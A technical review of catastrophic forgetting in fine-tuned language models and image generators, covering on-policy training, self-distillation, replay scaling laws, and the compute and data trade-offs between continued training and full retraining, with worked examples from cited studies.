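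To guard against forgetting, DreamBooth also trains on pictures of other dogs when it learns a particular dog, so that the word "dog" keeps its general meaning. The correction uses the same kind of pictures but trains the fine-tuned model to match the original model's predictions rather than to predict the noise added to each picture. This brought average accuracy to within about two points of the original on every dataset in the table, without making the new subjects less recognisable. Changing fewer weights helped less. Custom Diffusion, which updates only part of the layers that connect text to image, still lost almost six points on food.

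Language models can lose safety behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests, in the same way. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) trained models for safety and then fine-tuned them on school mathematics problems. Safety scores fell as the fine-tuned models moved further from their starting points in KL divergence, although larger models lost less. Sabbaghi and colleagues recommend preparing for this during the original safety training by searching for a model whose behaviour stays good throughout a neighbourhood of similar models, so that later fine-tuning is less likely to undo that behaviour.

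### Training on the model's own outputs

A model that has not yet forgotten the old distribution can still produce samples from it. *On-policy* training makes use of this by having the model learn from outputs it generates during training. Reinforcement learning, for example, scores these outputs with a reward and makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Ordinary fine-tuning is *off-policy* because its examples come from a fixed dataset.

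The two kinds of training correspond to different directions of the KL divergence. Fine-tuning minimises the *forward* KL, KL(data ‖ model), which is an average over the data. On-policy methods often minimise the *reverse* KL, KL(model ‖ target), which is an average over the model's own outputs. In the two-mode model without overlap, if the target gives the old mode a share α, the part of the reverse KL that depends on β is

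β log(β/α) + (1 − β) log[(1 − β)/(1 − α)]

This is zero at β = α, so the old mode survives.

The target matters more here than the direction. Forward KL toward the same target would also give β = α, and reverse KL toward the new distribution alone would give β = 0. The advantage of reverse KL is that it needs no stored samples of old data, provided that something else supplies a target that includes the old mode. In reinforcement learning, that can be a frozen copy of the original model. Training maximises the average reward minus τ times the KL divergence from this reference model, and the best possible result is

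p(x) ∝ p_ref(x) e^(r(x)/τ)

where r(x) is the reward. Old outputs become less probable if they earn lower rewards, but they don't disappear.

Reverse KL also limits drift. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan show that if the old mode is already correct, only old samples that look as if they belong to the new mode can move it. This protection is weakest when the new data resemble the old. For two Gaussian modes of equal weight, the share of such samples is at most 0.6% when the centres are six standard deviations apart, but the bound rises to 30% at two standard deviations.

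Simulations by Chen and colleagues show that a model must be able to represent the old and new modes separately to keep the old one. They trained each model until its overlap with the new mode had improved by 0.9. A single Gaussian had to leave the old mode to reach the new one, and its overlap with the old mode fell by 0.70 under reverse KL and 0.64 under forward KL. With two components, the overlap fell by 0.12 under forward KL, while reverse KL left the old mode largely intact.

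### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared fine-tuning to reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen 2.5, a language model with 3 billion parameters, on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. They also trained a 7-billion-parameter robot controller to pick up a can. The reinforcement learning used GRPO, which samples several answers to each prompt and favours those that score above the group's average. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct, with no penalty for moving away from the original model.

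They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved. To measure forgetting in the language models, they used six unrelated benchmarks covering skills such as common-sense reasoning and programming. Scores on these benchmarks hardly changed as the models improved at the new task through reinforcement learning, whereas improvement through fine-tuning came with substantial forgetting, especially in mathematics.

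There was no KL penalty, so the reference model cannot explain the difference. Shenfeld and colleagues' explanation is that many different output distributions can solve the same task, and on-policy training finds one close to the original. Suppose a model gives answer A with probability 0.6, B with 0.3 and C with 0.1, and that both B and C are correct. Training the model on only the correct answers it generates moves the probabilities to 0.75 for B and 0.25 for C. The KL divergence of this new distribution from the original is log(1/0.4) ≈ 0.92, the smallest possible for a model that is always correct. Training on a fixed dataset in which the answer is always C also produces a model that is always correct, but the divergence is log(1/0.1) ≈ 2.30.

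To test this explanation, Shenfeld and colleagues trained a small network to classify clothing and to tell even digits from odd ones, then fine-tuned it on the digits alone. Any even label counted as correct for an image of an even digit, so the task had many solutions. The KL divergence from the original network, measured on the new task, explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing. The change in the network's weights, scaled by an estimate of curvature, explained only 58%, which suggests that the curvature approximation works poorly for the large weight changes in full training runs. For the language models, KL divergence explained 71% of the variation.

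The small network also let Shenfeld and colleagues work out which correct labels would keep it closest to its original outputs. When they used those labels for ordinary fine-tuning, the network forgot less than it did with reinforcement learning. Forgetting therefore depended on which solution the training led to, not on whether the method was reinforcement learning. They can't fully explain why divergence on the new task should predict damage to old ones.

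Chen and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters. Removing the KL penalty from reinforcement learning made little difference in most of their tests. Fine-tuning on correct answers from the original model still caused considerable forgetting, but generating new answers at the start of each pass through the data reduced it substantially. So the training answers need to come from a recent version of the model, though not necessarily the current one.

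### Learning from examples without a reward

Someone with a few examples of a new task may have no way to score new outputs. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani et al., 2026) proposes *self-distillation*, in which the same model acts as both teacher and student. The teacher sees a question and an example answer, while the student sees only the question. The student writes an answer, and training moves its probability for each token toward the teacher's. The method relies on the model's ability to learn from an example in its prompt without changing its weights.

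Self-distillation trains a model to match a teacher, which is the same model with an example in its prompt. On a tool-use task, Qwen 2.5 7B answered 42% of questions correctly on its own and 100% with an example. The teacher's outputs had a KL divergence of 0.68 from the original model's, compared with 1.26 for a model fine-tuned on the same examples. In another test, the model was trained on facts about natural disasters that happened after its original training. It got every detail right in 89% of answers after self-distillation and 80% after fine-tuning. When the model learned three skills in sequence, self-distillation preserved the earlier skills, while fine-tuning lost them as soon as training on the next skill began.

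Self-distillation took about 2.5 times as much computation as fine-tuning and four times as long. It also did worse than fine-tuning on a 3-billion-parameter model, which was not good enough at learning from examples in its prompt. Some forgetting remained even in the larger models.

### When the protection fails

Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan identify several conditions under which on-policy training can still lose the old mode:

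- **The reference model has already forgotten.** Reweighting its outputs cannot restore a mode to which it gives zero probability.
- **The KL penalty is too weak.** Suppose the reference model gives both modes equal weight and new outputs earn one more unit of reward than old ones. With τ = 0.5, the best share for the old mode is 12%, but with τ = 0.1 it is only 0.005%. For TTT-Discover, a method that puts extra weight on the highest rewards, the best share is exactly zero unless the penalty exceeds a threshold.
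- **The teacher has nothing to anchor it.** In self-distillation, the teacher's weights usually follow a running average of the student's. The guarantee requires the examples to keep pulling the teacher toward a fixed target that includes the old mode. Without that pull, student and teacher can drift together.
- **Old outputs become too rare to sample.** If the old mode has a share of 1%, a batch of 64 outputs has a 53% chance of containing none of it, and the update then resembles training on new data alone. Replacing 5% of the samples with old data reduces that chance to 2%. Weighting the samples to correct for the replacement leaves the objective unchanged.

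On-policy training does not always prevent forgetting. In *Denser ≠ Better*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics, science, tool use and programming in turn, comparing GRPO with SDPO, a form of self-distillation in which the teacher sees feedback on the student's attempts. With a frozen teacher, SDPO raised the mathematics score from 32.71% to 56.42%, but the score fell to 34.38% by the end of the sequence. Tool use ended at 9.93%, compared with 48.90% for the original model. With a teacher that followed the student quickly, the model collapsed after the third task. GRPO learned less mathematics at first, reaching 44.67%, but finished above the original model in every category.

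By contrast, *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) found that SDPO balanced learning and forgetting better than GRPO after training on a single programming task. Damage may build up over a sequence of tasks without showing after just one. Wang and colleagues also found that SDPO did the most harm to skills at an intermediate distance from the training task, close enough for the update to affect them but too different to benefit. The failure with a frozen teacher is harder to explain with the two-mode theory, which gives each mode its own parameters and so leaves out most of the interference from shared weights.

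The learning rate may affect forgetting more than the source of the training outputs does. In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) trained weaker language models to imitate stronger ones, independently varying the learning rate, the direction of the KL divergence and the model that wrote the training outputs. The learning rate largely determined how much the models forgot. Chen and colleagues also found that a lower learning rate reduced forgetting in ordinary fine-tuning, but the model failed to match its earlier performance on the new task, even with five times as many passes through the data.

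## How much forgetting does a given amount of adaptation cost?

*Replay* means mixing old data into the training on new data. In language models, a mix with 1% old data can remove much of the forgetting, and larger fractions sometimes also improve performance on the new data. How much replay a model needs depends on its size, the amount of new data and how different that data is from the old.

### A formula for forgetting

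In *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025) trained five language models similar to GPT-2, with between 41 million and 1.27 billion parameters, on about 100 tokens of general web text per parameter. They then fine-tuned the models on twelve kinds of text, including scientific papers from arXiv, emails, computer code and mathematics exercises. They used 300,000 to 30 million new tokens and replay fractions of 0, 0.1%, 0.5%, 1% and 5%, across 1,500 runs. In every run, the held-out loss on new data fell and then rose. They measured forgetting when this loss was lowest, since a careful user would stop training there.

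This formula fits the results:

L_old(after) = L_old(before) + A · D^β / [(1 + Bp) · N]^α + E

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of different new tokens, and p is the replay fraction. The other letters are positive constants, fitted separately for each kind of text:

- **D^β** makes forgetting grow with the amount of new data. A larger dataset takes more steps to learn, so the model moves further from its starting point.
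- **N^α** makes forgetting shrink as the model grows.
- **1 + Bp** gives replay the same effect as extra parameters. Bethune and colleagues interpret this as a fraction p of the parameters being reserved for the old data and working B times as efficiently there. This is an interpretation of the fit, since they did not look for such parameters inside the models.
- **E** is a rise in the old loss that remains however large the model or small the dataset.

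For arXiv papers, the fitted values are α = 0.74, β = 0.30, A = 1,523, B = 544 and E = 0.06. A model with 334 million parameters and 3 million new tokens then has a predicted rise in old loss of

no replay: 1,523 × 3,000,000^0.30 / 334,000,000^0.74 + 0.06 ≈ 0.066 + 0.06 = 0.126

1% replay: 0.066 / 6.44^0.74 + 0.06 ≈ 0.017 + 0.06 = 0.077

These calculations use plain counts of parameters and tokens. Entering both in millions would give a rise in loss of about 29, which is not credible because guessing at random from the models' 32,000 possible tokens gives a loss of only 10.4. A rise of 0.126 means the correct token's probability falls by about 12% on average (geometric mean), and a rise of 0.077 means it falls by about 7%.

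The formula's average error is about 0.5% of the old loss. If the old loss is 3, that is 0.015, or a fifth of the predicted rise with 1% replay. The formula extrapolates fairly well. When Bethune and colleagues fitted it using only models of up to 334 million parameters and datasets of up to 3 million tokens, it predicted the old loss of larger models on larger datasets with an average error of 0.83%.

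### Does 1% of old data prevent forgetting?

Bethune and colleagues' formula implies that 1% replay reduces forgetting of the original data, although they conclude that it prevents it. In the arXiv example, 1% replay removes three quarters of the part of the rise that depends on model size and data, but only 39% of the total rise, because it does not reduce E. Raising replay to 5% brings the total down to 0.066, and no amount of replay can bring it below 0.06.

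They attribute E to the learning rate. During pretraining, the learning rate fell gradually to one hundredth of its peak, which helps a model settle into a low loss. Fine-tuning then used a constant rate of one thirtieth of the peak. Raising the rate again undoes some of this benefit, even if the model trains only on old data. E is 0.05 or 0.06 for all twelve kinds of text, which is consistent with the new data not causing it. However, the experiments replayed at most 5% old data, so they did not test the explanation by training on old data alone. If it is correct, a different learning-rate schedule might reduce E.

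Training with only 1% old data can help because making old texts rare adds little to a language model's loss per token. In the two-mode model, training with 1% old data leaves the old mode with 1% of the output, which adds log(1/0.01) ≈ 4.6 to the loss on an old sample. For a language model, a sample is a whole text, and once the first few words show that a text is of the old kind, the model can predict the rest as well as before. Spread over 1,024 tokens, the length of text these models processed at once, the penalty is only 0.0045 per token. The forgetting that Bethune and colleagues measured must therefore come mostly from damage to the model's predictions within old texts, not from old texts becoming rare.

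The amount of old data needed is also small in absolute terms. In one run with 1% replay, the model reached its lowest loss on the new data after about 1,800 steps, when it had seen only 600,000 old tokens. With too few distinct old tokens, however, the model can overfit them too. This began to happen when Bethune and colleagues limited the number of distinct old tokens and fine-tuned on a large new dataset, so that the model saw the same old tokens many times.

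### Model size, distance and amount of data

The arXiv formula gives these rises in old loss:

| Parameters | New tokens | No replay | 1% replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 million | 3 million | 0.371 | 0.138 |
| 334 million | 3 million | 0.126 | 0.077 |
| 1.27 billion | 3 million | 0.084 | 0.066 |
| 334 million | 300,000 | 0.093 | 0.068 |
| 334 million | 30 million | 0.191 | 0.093 |

Bethune and colleagues suggest that small models forget more than large ones because they lack the capacity to store new knowledge without overwriting old knowledge. Their experiments can't separate the effect of capacity from that of the amount of pretraining, since the larger models were also pretrained on more text.

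Data that differ more from the original text cause more forgetting, probably because the model has to change more to fit them. With 334 million parameters and 3 million tokens, the predicted rise without replay is 0.196 for mathematics exercises, which look very little like web text, and 0.082 for Wikipedia. With 1% replay, the predicted rises are almost the same, at 0.065 and 0.066, so replay helps most where forgetting would otherwise be worst.

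More new data reduces overfitting but increases forgetting. A larger dataset takes longer to memorise, so the model improves for more steps before its held-out loss starts to rise, and the extra steps move it further from the old distribution. Bethune and colleagues fitted a second formula, for the loss on new data, which allows this improvement to be compared with the added forgetting. Going from 300,000 to 30 million arXiv tokens lowers the new loss of the 334-million-parameter model from about 2.26 to 1.91. The same change increases forgetting by about 0.10 without replay, but by only 0.025 with 1% replay.

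The formula suggests that very small datasets cause little forgetting. For ten documents of 500 tokens each, it predicts a rise of 0.07, nearly all of it from E. This prediction is an extrapolation, since the dataset is 60 times smaller than the smallest one tested. It also assumes that training stops at the lowest held-out loss, and that point is hard to find with only ten documents.

### When old data improve the new task

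Replay can also reduce the loss on new data. When Bethune and colleagues fine-tuned on 900,000 tokens of emails, a little replay lowered the held-out loss on emails, but too much raised it again. The effect was small, so they left the replay fraction out of their formula for the loss on new data.

Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, found a larger benefit using much more replay. They pretrained models with 150 million parameters on general web text, then fine-tuned them on 4 million tokens of computer code (StarCoder), mathematics (FineMath) or instructions with answers (Flan). Each run processed 4 billion tokens in total, including repetitions, so any replay during fine-tuning meant less pretraining. They tried replay fractions from 25% to 87.5%, and tuned the learning rate and the number of repetitions of the new data to make plain fine-tuning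 a strong baseline.

They report the benefit as *data efficiency*. They first trained models with a fixed reference method on 4 to 64 million target tokens and fitted a curve relating the loss to the amount of data. The curve converts any other model's loss into the number of target tokens the reference method would need to match it. If plain fine-tuning is equivalent to 10 million tokens and replay to 18.7 million, replay has improved data efficiency by a factor of 1.87, though the loss itself may have changed only slightly.

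Kotha and Liang also tested *mid-training*, in which the target data come at the end of pretraining instead of in a separate fine-tuning stage. The learning rate rises briefly, stays constant for most of the run and falls sharply over the last 10%. The loss improves fastest during that last part, so it is a good time to train on scarce data.

| Target data | Replay in fine-tuning | Replay in mid-training | Replay and earlier target data |
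|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder | 1.09 | 1.53 | 1.53 |
| FineMath | 1.49 | 1.85 | 2.49 |
| Flan | 1.87 | 2.06 | 4.80 |

The first column of results is relative to plain fine-tuning, and the other two are relative to mid-training without replay. (One figure caption in the paper attributes 1.87 and 2.06 to FineMath, but the text and the detailed results attribute them to Flan.) In the last column, some of the target data could also appear in the first stage of training. When three quarters of it did, replay in the second stage no longer helped and sometimes made the loss worse.

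Switching from fine-tuning to mid-training mattered more than replay. Without any replay, the switch improved data efficiency by a factor of 9.92 for StarCoder, 6.37 for FineMath and 2.77 for Flan. Most people who fine-tune a published model can't use this method, because it requires the optimiser state and a copy of the model from before its learning rate fell. Kotha and Liang call on developers to release both.

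They also tested replay when fine-tuning published Llama 3 models with 8 billion parameters. One model learned to navigate websites from human demonstrations. Its accuracy was 32.86% without replay, and adding general conversations and instructions improved it by up to 4.5%. This general data helped more than demonstrations from a different web-navigation dataset. They trained another model on 200 million tokens of Basque, and adding general web text improved its accuracy on a Basque reasoning test by up to 2%. They added the replay data to the fine-tuning data instead of replacing some of it, so a replay fraction of 50% doubled the number of training steps.

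### Why old data might help

Kotha and Liang propose two explanations. The first is instability. The loss jumps during the first few steps of fine-tuning and takes time to recover. Replay makes the change of data less abrupt. It also lengthens the fine-tuning stage, which gives the model more steps to recover. They have not shown that the jump does lasting harm.

The second explanation is that old data reduce overfitting to a small, noisy sample. Suppose, as the simplest case, that we are estimating an average that differs from the old one by 0.32, and that each measurement has random noise with a variance of 1. With ten new measurements, the expected squared error is 1/10 = 0.100. Adding ten old measurements halves the error from noise to 1/20 = 0.050, but it also pulls the estimate halfway toward the old average, which adds 0.16² ≈ 0.026. The total falls to 0.076. With 90 old measurements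 instead of ten, the total rises to 0.093, so too much replay loses most of the benefit.

Kotha and Liang demonstrate the same effect with linear regression in 400 dimensions. Fitting fewer than 400 new points exactly could give a larger error than guessing at random, and replay greatly reduced it. A penalty on large changes to the weights worked even better in this simplified problem, but its nearest equivalent in real language models, weight decay, made little difference. The regression is a plausible explanation of why replay helps, but it doesn't predict which other remedies will work.

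Baek, Monti and colleagues (2026), in *The Finetuner's Fallacy*, partly replicated this result with a 1-billion-parameter model and 300 million tokens of music notation. Using 10% replay again lowered the loss on new data, and more replay slowed overfitting. But a model that saw the music only in fine-tuning, with replay, did worse than one that had also seen it as a small share of its pretraining data and was fine-tuned without replay. Seeing the music in pretraining also reduced forgetting, since the model had less left to learn in fine-tuning.

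This advantage depends on having enough new data. When Baek and colleagues mixed only 3 or 30 million tokens of music into a long pretraining run, the run repeated them so often that the model overfitted, and the benefit shrank or became negative. Kotha and Liang gained from early exposure with 4 million tokens, but their whole training run was one-fiftieth as long.

### Competition for training time and capacity

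Adaptation and retention are not strictly opposed, since replay can improve both. They do compete for training time. Thede, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Replay on Demand*, trained models with 4 to 35 billion parameters on legal or German text, using about 12 billion tokens per run. At this fixed budget, every old token takes the place of a new one, and more replay generally meant less adaptation. These are their results for German:

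| Model | New loss, no replay | New loss, 32% replay | Rise in old loss, no replay | Rise in old loss, 32% replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.793 | 1.807 | 0.419 | 0.019 |
| Nemotron-30B | 1.812 | 1.818 | 0.437 | 0.130 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 1.777 | 1.753 | 0.483 | 0.027 |

For two of the models, replay raised the new loss by about 0.01 and prevented most of the forgetting. For the third, it reduced both the new loss and the forgetting. Thede and colleagues ran each setting only once, so the small differences in new loss may be due to chance. The Qwen models may also have forgotten more than the test shows. Their original training data are not public, so both the replay and the test used data from Nemotron, which the models may simply have learned to predict better. Replay did protect their general abilities, though less completely. Across four groups of benchmarks, it reduced the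 9-billion-parameter model's average drop from 10.8 to 3.9 percentage points.

Replay fractions of 1% may be too small for datasets this large. When a Nemotron model with 12 billion parameters trained on legal text with 10% replay, its loss on the old data still rose by 0.125. This agrees with the finding that forgetting grows with the amount of new data. It is less clear whether larger models forget less, because without replay the largest Qwen model forgot slightly more than the smaller one. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) likewise found that larger models forgot only marginally less after continued pretraining on a specialised domain.

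Thede and colleagues improve the trade-off by choosing the replay fraction during training. Their method scores each old passage by how much its loss has risen since training began, and each new passage by how far its loss exceeds that of a model already specialised in the new domain. It then trains on the highest-scoring passages. The replay fraction starts at zero, because the model has forgotten nothing yet, and grows to between 19% and 32% by the end. On legal text, this reduced the Nemotron model's forgetting from 0.125 to 0.071 at about the same new loss as 10% replay. The method needs a specialised model first, but that model can be smaller than the one being trained.

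Longer training can also reduce the competition. When Thede and colleagues trained the fixed-replay models until they stopped improving, the loss on new data fell further, but some runs needed more than twice the original training budget. Bethune and colleagues also let each run continue until it reached its lowest loss on new data. They found that 1% replay did not worsen performance on the new task, but replay increased the number of steps needed to reach that lowest loss.

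If a model has no capacity left, more training cannot help it adapt without forgetting. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained small models mainly on English, then fine-tuned them on Spanish with a penalty for changing their predictions on text like the original data. A model with 6 million parameters trained on 20 tokens per parameter learned Spanish without getting worse at English, but the same model trained on 17,000 tokens per parameter could improve at Spanish only by getting worse at English. They cite earlier estimates that language models can store 2 to 4 bits per parameter, which would give this model room for only 1.5 to 3 megabytes of information.

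Marek and colleagues also separated the two factors that were linked in the earlier study. They found that models with longer pretraining forgot more than others of the same size, and that larger models forgot less than smaller ones with the same loss before fine-tuning. Both results support the capacity explanation, although most of their models had fewer than 50 million parameters. Developers now train some small models on up to 60,000 tokens per parameter to make them cheap to run, and these may be the hardest to update without forgetting.

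Lowering the learning rate can also reduce forgetting, but it slows training. Marek and colleagues found that a lower rate helped up to a point, but halving an already low rate doubled the number of steps needed to reach the same loss on the new data. With replay, they could use a high rate to finish much sooner and avoid most of the forgetting that a high rate usually causes.

### Image generators

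Image generators can also retain more of their earlier abilities without adapting less well. Laria and colleagues tested a correction that keeps the fine-tuned model's predictions close to the original's. It restored most of the model's lost ability to recognize unrelated objects. Generated images matched the new subject about as closely as they did without the correction, scoring 0.428 rather than 0.424 on a similarity measure based on DINO, an image-recognition network. They matched their prompts slightly less well, with that score falling from 0.790 to 0.780.

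Replay can preserve variety too. *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting and Mode Collapse in Text-to-Image Diffusion via Latent Replay* (2025) fine-tuned a text-to-image model on a sequence of subjects. The diversity score for pictures of dogs was 1.13 after plain fine-tuning, 1.17 with ordinary replay and 1.66 with *latent replay*. Latent replay stores the model's compressed internal representations of images instead of the images. Ordinary replay's small gain suggests that the form of the old data can matter as well as the amount.

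*T2I-ConBench* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) made a broader comparison of ten ways to teach an image generator a sequence of particular objects, animals and human poses. No method was best on every measure: performance on each task, the quality of ordinary images, and the ability to combine things learned at different times. Even training on all the new tasks together did not succeed on every one, so some of the difficulty comes from learning the tasks rather than from forgetting. The replay method stored 10% of the images from each completed task but none from the original training data, so the results can't show whether replaying 1% of those data would protect an image generator as it does a language model. Neither this study nor that of Laria and colleagues can show how forgetting in image generators changes with model size or the amount of new data, because *T2I-ConBench* kept the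 starting model and datasets fixed and Laria and colleagues used five images for every subject.

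## What does full retraining cost, and what does it buy?

Full retraining has no later stage in which the model could forget the old data, but Peng and Vidal point out that it can waste memory and computation.

### The cost of one training run

For a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, training takes about

C ≈ 6ND

arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens processed. Running the model on one token takes about 2N operations, because each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Training also has to work out how the loss depends on each parameter, which takes about 4N more.

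Bethune and colleagues pretrained their largest model, which has 1.27 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens:

6 × (1.27 × 10⁹) × 10¹¹ ≈ 7.6 × 10²⁰ operations

Their fine-tuning runs lasted 12,000 steps. At the batch size used in pretraining, 112 sequences of 1,024 tokens, that makes 1.38 billion tokens:

6 × (1.27 × 10⁹) × (1.38 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.0 × 10¹⁹ operations

Fine-tuning therefore takes about 1.4% as much compute as pretraining. The gap is far wider when data is very scarce. Fine-tuning for a hundred passes over ten 500-token documents would take about 3.8 × 10¹⁵ operations, while retraining from scratch to add those documents would take 200,000 times as many.

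Poleg's *The price of the frontier* reports that the most expensive training run up to July 2026 cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4 in 2023. The figure, from a database kept by the research group Epoch AI, covers hardware and energy for the run itself and is quite uncertain. Staff are an additional cost. In an earlier study, Epoch AI estimated that they account for 29–49% of the cost of developing a model, compared with 2–6% for energy.

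A developer who retrains with a known recipe can skip much of the research behind the first model. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training runs of released models such as GPT-4.5.

### The cost of repeated updates

Suppose that new data arrive in k equal batches of n tokens, and the developer retrains from scratch on everything after each one. The total number of tokens processed is

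n + 2n + … + kn = nk(k + 1)/2

which grows with the square of the number of batches. Training once on each batch as it arrives takes only nk tokens. For ten batches the totals are 55n and 10n, and for a hundred they are 5,050n and 100n. Replay at a fixed fraction p divides the smaller total by 1 − p. With 50% replay, ten updates take 20n tokens, so the cost still grows in proportion to the number of batches.

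When the new batches are tiny, nearly all the compute for retraining goes to the old data. If a model trained on 100 billion tokens receives ten later batches of 1 million tokens each, retraining after every batch takes just over 1 trillion tokens, while training once on just the new batches takes 10 million. Retraining less often saves money but leaves the model out of date for longer.

### Continuing or starting again

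In *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models*, Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues (2024) made an early large comparison of continued pretraining with training from scratch on the old and new data combined. They pretrained models on 300 billion tokens of mostly English text, then continued on a newer English dataset or on German. They raised the learning rate again at the start of the second stage, then let it fall, and used 5% replay for English and 25% for German.

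| New data | Parameters | Tokens, continued | Average loss | Tokens, from scratch | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 405 million | 300 billion | 2.37 | 600 billion | 2.35 |
| English | 10 billion | 300 billion | 1.89 | 600 billion | 1.87 |
| German | 405 million | 200 billion | 1.75 | 500 billion | 1.75 |

Continuing to train the first model took 2 to 2.5 times less computation than full retraining and reached nearly the same average loss. The saving comes entirely from reusing that model, since both approaches used the same number of tokens when its original training is included.

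In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) tested a much longer sequence of updates and included the initial training in their token count. They trained 3-billion-parameter models in sequence on 114 monthly web snapshots, from May 2013 to July 2024. In their most successful method, half of each update's tokens came from the new month and half from earlier ones, and the peak learning rate fell from month to month. This took 440 billion tokens in total. Training seven models from scratch, about one every two years, took 1.16 trillion tokens, 2.6 times as many. The two approaches had almost the same loss on older months, and continued training had a lower loss on current ones.

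How much continued training saves depends heavily on how often the model would otherwise be retrained. By the same accounting, retraining after every monthly snapshot would have taken about 18.8 trillion tokens, 43 times as many as continued training. A single retraining at the end took 220 billion, half as many as continued training. Starting from scratch is therefore the better choice for someone who needs only one up-to-date model and has no old one to build on. Continued training also did worse on some tests. Its loss on documentation for NumPy, an established programming library, was about 0.03 higher than the retrained models' loss.

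A long first stage can reduce the benefit of the second. Liew and Kato (2025), in *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, trained more than 450 language models in two stages and fitted this formula to the final loss on the second dataset:

L = A · D₁^(−α₁) · D₂^(−α₂ + α₃ log D₁) + E

D₁ and D₂ are the numbers of tokens in the first and second stages, and the other letters are positive constants. More first-stage training gives a better starting point but makes each additional second-stage token less useful. With the invented values α₂ = 0.4 and α₃ = 0.01, after a first stage of 1 billion tokens, doubling D₂ removes 13% of the reducible loss. After a first stage of 100 billion, it removes 10%.

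Liew and Kato also enlarged a model from 0.5 to 1 billion parameters by copying its layers. The enlarged model learned faster than a new 1-billion-parameter model at first, but with enough second-stage tokens the new model overtook it. They did not show a similar reversal for models that stayed the same size. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) compared Portuguese language models by total computation, including the original pretraining, and found that adapted strong multilingual models performed better for the computation used than models trained from scratch.

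Merely starting from the old weights does not guarantee a saving. Verwimp, Hacohen and Tuytelaars (2025), in *Same accuracy, twice as fast*, took an image classifier that knew 70 classes and continued training it on all the data for 100. It learned no faster than a new network and never quite matched its accuracy. They then made four changes:

- They shrank the old weights to 40% of their size and added a little random noise.
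- They penalised weights for moving far from their initial random values.
- They sampled the easiest and hardest old images less often.
- They lowered the learning rate sooner.

With these changes, the classifier needed 2.65 times less computation than a well-tuned new network when 10 of the 100 classes were new, and 2.30 times less when 70 were. The saving was somewhat larger with less new data, although every run had access to all the old data.

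For diffusion models, the evidence concerns quality more than cost. *Trajectory Replay* (2026) uses joint training on all data as the upper bound for methods that learn image classes in sequence. Huang and colleagues found that replay matched joint training at combining concepts learned at different times, which they attribute partly to the small datasets. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026) describes retraining diffusion models from scratch each round on a growing pool of images. In one of its four settings, the researchers instead continued training the previous model at a lower learning rate from the fourth round onward. To get a figure comparable to the 2.6 for language models, researchers would need to measure how much computation each approach takes to reach the same image quality.

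### Data, storage and testing

Full retraining may be impossible even for someone who can pay for the computation. Li and colleagues note that old data can expire and have to be removed. Licences can end, and people can ask a company to delete their data. Many developers never release their training data. When Kotha and Liang fine-tuned Llama 3 on Basque, they had to substitute a public dataset for the model's pretraining data. The new data may be private too. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* gives the examples of support conversations, legal filings and clinical notes. If a hospital cannot share its notes and the model's developer will not share its training text, nobody can assemble the joint dataset.

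Storage is usually a smaller problem. Verwimp and colleagues estimate that hard disk space for ImageNet-21k, a 1.13-terabyte image dataset, costs about $12, while renting processors for one training run costs $780 to $980. The training estimate is rough because it uses the running time of an early translation model. Cloud storage, at about $30 a month, would cost as much as that run after two or three years.

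Retraining a model also means repeating the later stages of training and the tests of accuracy and safety, because the new weights may behave differently even where the data have not changed. *Tucano 2 Cool*, for example, trained each base model in these later stages on example answers and then on preferences between answers. Fine-tuning also requires new tests, since it can weaken safety behaviour, but it does not necessarily require repeating every stage.

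### What starting again buys

Full retraining uses the old and new data throughout, so both distributions influence every weight update. Continued training starts from weights fitted only to the old data, and some of their influence may persist. To test this, Li and colleagues took a model trained on the first month of data and trained it on the other 113 months all at once. It averaged 49.9 on 22 general tests, compared with 50.6 for a model trained from scratch on all the months. The gap is small and may partly reflect the data mix, since the first month supplied far more than its share of the continued model's data.

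Full retraining also lets the new data shape what the network learns from the beginning, which reduced overfitting in the music experiments of *The Finetuner's Fallacy*. Such gains can offset part of the extra training cost if they let a smaller model do the same job. The paper calculates that a 1-billion-parameter model pretrained with specialised data becomes cheaper overall than a fine-tuned 3-billion-parameter model after processing about 1 trillion tokens for users.

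Retraining from scratch also makes it easier to change the model's design, including its tokenizer, the component that divides text into tokens. Ibrahim and colleagues used a tokenizer built for their original English dataset, and they warn that it could become the main limit on performance when new text differs greatly from the old. A developer who retrains from scratch can build a tokenizer for both. For some simple models, though, an exact update can reproduce the result of joint training without a restart.

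### Ten new samples among a million

Joint training does not solve the problem of having very few new samples. Suppose that a developer adds ten paintings to a million photographs and retrains an image generator from scratch. The average loss is

L = (1,000,000 × L_old + 10 × L_new) / 1,000,010

so the paintings hardly affect it. If a change to the weights lowers the loss on paintings by 1 but raises the loss on photographs by just 0.00002, the average loss rises, and training will tend to reject the change. In the two-mode model, where the output shares come to match the data shares, the generator would produce one painting per 100,000 images. A text label could let users request paintings directly, but the network would still have had little incentive to learn how to make them well.

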